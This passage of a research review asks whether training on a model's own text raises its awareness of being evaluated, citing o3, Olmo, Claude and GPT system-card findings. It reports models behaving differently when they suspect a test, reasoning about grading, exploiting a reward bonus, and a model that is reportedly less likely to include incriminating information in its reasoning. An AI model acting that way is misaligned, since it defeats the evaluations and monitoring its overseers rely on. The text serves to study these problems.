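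Later training, between the end of this reinforcement learning and the release of o3, changed the rate of metagaming unevenly. The rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test about falsifying logs, changed little in an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score blocks deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall occurred because the model's reasons changed or because it tends to leave them out of its reasoning.

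Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in deployment.

### Longer reasoning and changes in wording

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention a test. If it has a 3% chance of doing so in every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it has a 5.9% chance in 2,000 tokens. Doubling the length would be enough to produce an increase like the one between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1.

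OpenAI's results count against this explanation for o3. In the test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Researchers could check this for Olmo by comparing mentions per 1,000 tokens.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help models detect tests when researchers ask them directly, either. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models which of 500 chat transcripts came from evaluations. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Turning on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode changed the score by less than 0.015.

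A change in wording can have a similar effect to a change in length. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that comments about being tested rose by about 30% between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and changes in how they were phrased, rather than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

### Tests that look artificial

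If every checkpoint receives the same prompts, artificial-looking tests can't explain why mentions of testing rise during training. But the model may still be recognising that the tests look artificial. In Bharadwaj and Kirk's study, Fortress, which has the most realistic and detailed prompts, drew the fewest mentions of testing. Nguyen and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations could pick out existing safety evaluations, perhaps because the evaluations already look artificial to the model.

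*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that evaluation awareness depends more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Measured rates of awareness can therefore depend partly on the system prompt.

Nayan and colleagues directly tested how much models rely on format to recognize tests. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions and stock phrases, so a model can do well by treating anything in that format as a test. They used 5,733 prompts in which some real-use requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on this set, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, because both had been classifying by format. The best model on the harder set still reached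 0.622, so not every model relies on format alone.

### Base models and chat models

In 2024, Laine and colleagues found that chat models scored higher on the Situational Awareness Dataset than the base models they came from, but no higher on tests of general knowledge. Post-training seemed to teach the models something specific to their own situation.

Newer results on detecting tests agree. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds a more regular relationship with size, but it uses classifiers on the models' activations instead of their answers. Either way, size can't explain differences between checkpoints of one model.

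These scores are not very robust. When Nayan and colleagues lightly reworded the dataset's questions about developer oversight without changing their meaning, average accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points. Accuracy dropped significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in others.

The advantage of chat models is also weak evidence about the effect of self-generated data. Instruction tuning usually includes text by people and other models, and some of it describes the model as an AI assistant. A base model asked "Are you under developer oversight?" may continue the text as a human character, for whom the correct answer would be different.

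### Facts learned from documents

A model could know about tests because it has read about them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied this experimentally in *Taken out of context*. They were concerned that papers and code describing safety tests end up in pretraining data, so a model might recall how a test works when it first encounters it. By their definition, a situationally aware model knows how developers build and test models like it, recognises which stage it is in, and understands that this knowledge applies to itself. They judged that base models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best, and lacked the second and third of these abilities.

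Their experiment tested only one component, the ability to act on a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". The training data contained no German. They then asked the model to answer an English question as Pangolin.

When trained on one description per chatbot, repeated 300 times, the model succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model. The paper attributes this difference to noise. When trained on 300 different paraphrases of each description, the model succeeded 17% of the time. A harder version of the test named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine information from two documents. It succeeded at most 9% of the time on this version.

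A second experiment added reinforcement learning, which makes it the most relevant to self-generated data. A small model, LLaMA-7B, wrote film reviews in reply to English prompts. The reward for a review $y$ was

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \times \text{German}(y)$$

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1, and the second term adds 10 points if the review is in German. One version of the model had read about Pangolin beforehand and the other hadn't. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German.

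The version that hadn't read about Pangolin learned to write cheerful English reviews, levelled off at a reward of about 0.95, and never found the bonus. After 500 steps, the version that had read about it wrote in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Both trained on their own attempts with the same reward, so the difference came from the documents, which made the behavior possible for reinforcement learning to amplify.

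Afterwards the model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named *other* chatbots. It had relied on the fact about Pangolin to discover the behaviour but no longer used it. Something similar could happen with Olmo if SFT introduced a habit of mentioning tests, RLVR strengthened it, and it then became less dependent on any real sign of a test.

More recent work uses synthetic documents, which researchers write (usually with a language model's help) to give a model particular beliefs. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) used such documents to teach models about evaluations, and their paper's title gives the result: *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. Hua and colleagues (2025) used documents to teach a model that it adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when someone is evaluating it. Researchers can then tell from the extra type hints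 when the model treats a task as a test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. In both cases the knowledge came from documents, so the model didn't need to learn about itself from its own attempts.

### Awareness that models don't put into words

The type-hint method shows how much a model's behaviour can change in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, repeatedly resampled the reasoning of a model with the type-hint habit until the judge found no mention of testing. The model still used type hints more in tests than in ordinary tasks, by 7.0%. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) extends the approach with a marker that also works outside coding, and uses a model that researchers trained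 not to mention tests.

Researchers can also look for the distinction between real users and evaluators in a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from the study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. Heidari and colleagues averaged the differences in activations to get one direction per layer, and used each direction to separate real user messages from benchmark prompts. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models.

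In Olmo 3, the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent. SFT improved the separation, and DPO and RLVR left it about the same. The directions after SFT, DPO and RLVR were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

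RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of verbalised awareness from 3.8% to 6.1%, but the measured representation hardly changed. This fits the idea that training on its own attempts made Olmo more likely to mention a distinction it could already make. However, the evidence covers only one direction per layer, and RLVR could have changed how Olmo recognises tests in ways not captured by that direction. The benchmark prompts also differ from real messages in topic and length.

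On individual prompts, the evaluation-like direction barely predicted whether a model's output would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. Yet adding the direction to the activations raised the judge's scores, by as much as 1.5 points out of 3 in Qwen3-8B. A model can evidently encode the information and be able to express it, but usually not do so.

#### Frontier models

Developers have reported rising rates of evaluation awareness over successive models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a verbalised awareness rate of 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% in earlier models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, notes that awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 rose during training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, even though Anthropic had used a different training procedure. The increase is therefore less likely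 to be the result of an accident in one company's data, but the tests and judges vary too much to compare the rates precisely.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, now cover both what models say about being tested or trained and what their internal representations show. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model verbalises this awareness significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the model does not always verbalise.

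Some of the internal measurements come from a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Claude knows when you're testing it*, jeibros reports that this method found unverbalised suspicion of a test in 16% to 26% of Claude's safety-evaluation transcripts and in under 1% of real conversations. The Olmo studies lack this kind of comparison, which gives a rate of false alarms. Nobody can check the translations against what the model "really" believed, but making the tests more realistic lowered the rate of suspicion, as it should if the method works.

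Low rates of verbalised awareness are also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what the company's alignment tests can establish. It also reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a model mentions tests less often after further training, it may still recognise them as well as before.

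### Isolating the effect of a model's own text

No study appears to have varied self-generated data alone. The comparison of Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 comes closest, but Olmo 3.1 had more reinforcement learning, which means it trained on more of its own text, received more rewards and went through more updates. Any of these could matter. OpenAI compared checkpoints of a single o3 training run, without a parallel run on another model's attempts.

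To narrow this down, researchers could remove every mention of testing from Olmo's SFT data and repeat the later stages. If the mentions still increased in RLVR, the copied reasoning couldn't be their only source. Researchers could also run the experiment proposed earlier, which varies only the author of the training text, and keep the share of mentions the same in each set. They would need to give the trained copies both tests and real requests to judge, because only a better ability to tell the two apart would show that a model had learned more about its situation from its own text.
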